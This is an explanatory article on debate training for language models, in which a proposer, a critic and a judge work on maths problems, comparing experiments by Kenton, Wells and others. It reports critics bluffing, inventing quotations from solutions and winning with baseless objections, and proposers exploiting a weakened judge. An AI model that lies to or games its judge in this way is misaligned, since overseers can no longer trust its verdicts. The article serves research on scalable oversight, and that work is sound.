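Another experiment suggests that the critic could tell whether a solution was correct more reliably than it could convince the judge. It learned to classify solutions fairly well when the researchers rewarded it for matching the answer key, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or the critic's arguments may change them too rarely.

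### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge very quickly. One critique slowed this, and letting the proposer answer the critique slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and a critic but no rebuttal.

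The critic bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution, and the proposer responded in its rebuttals with more emphasis and accusations. Even so, the rebuttals seemed to turn the judge's attention back to the mathematics. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage. This agrees with Elasky and colleagues, who found that later speeches rarely improved a verdict.

The rebuttal also reduces the advantage of speaking second. As the researchers explain online, the critic can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack.

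### Better answers, worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran in 2026. In both experiments, a proposer and a critic trained on maths problems with a weaker judge, and the proposer became more accurate. But in Wells and colleagues' experiment, the critic learned to win with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

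The proposer's answers can improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse, because the proposer has an incentive to be right whenever right answers earn more on average than wrong ones. They do as long as Youden's J is above 0. Suppose 90% of the proposer's answers are right, and a misled judge approves 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Only 36% of the judge's verdicts are correct, but a right answer still earns three times as much on average as a wrong one, so the incentive remains.

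Whether this counts as success depends on what the debate is for. Google DeepMind plans to keep only the proposer's first answer when people use the trained model, so the critic's lies during training matter little as long as the answers improve. But a critic that lies is a serious problem for someone who wants to rely on the verdicts.

The two teams explain the hacking differently. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve nearly all of its problems and judge the solutions. They think this led the researchers to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiment, both proposer and critic still had a lot to learn. Wells and colleagues attribute the hacking to the rules, since their critic always gained from a rejection and spoke last. But the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had both advantages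 too, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference. The strict word limit is another likely reason, and chance may also have played a part, since Wells and colleagues reported only a single run of each format.

Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. But new rules can create new weaknesses. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes misaligned incentives among agents trained on prover-estimator debate, which theorists designed to handle flaws nobody can find.

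### Tasks without an answer key

In maths, researchers can hide the correct answers from the training process and still use them to check whether accuracy rises with the reward. If they ran the same experiment on essays, they could see the reward rise but not whether the essays were improving. Maths is also a sensible first test. Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training cannot improve answers that are easy to check, it almost certainly will not improve those that are hard to check.

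Passing that test is weaker evidence about harder cases. A judge that doubts the bookshop total of 295 can add the numbers again, and a critic who objects to 280 will eventually run out of false objections that survive a check. But a critic can always find something to dislike in an essay, and no calculation will settle whether the complaint matters. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on such tasks.

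In this experiment, as in the maths tests by Elasky and colleagues, the answer key covers only the final number, so a judge that sees a real error in the reasoning still has to work out the answer itself. A flaw that would count against an essay or a legal argument may be irrelevant to the verdict here.

Debates on moral questions offer some evidence of how judges behave when there is no answer key. In the simultaneous debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, Claude, as judge, chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters changed and argued both sides. The researchers suspect that Claude's existing views decided many of the verdicts. But a judge that responded only to the arguments would be just as consistent if one side of each question had the better case.

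For tasks like these, the Google DeepMind team suggests replacing the answer key with a stronger model that takes no part in the training. This could expose tricks that work only on the training judge, like those the consultants in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment seem to have learned. But it would miss any trick that works on both models.
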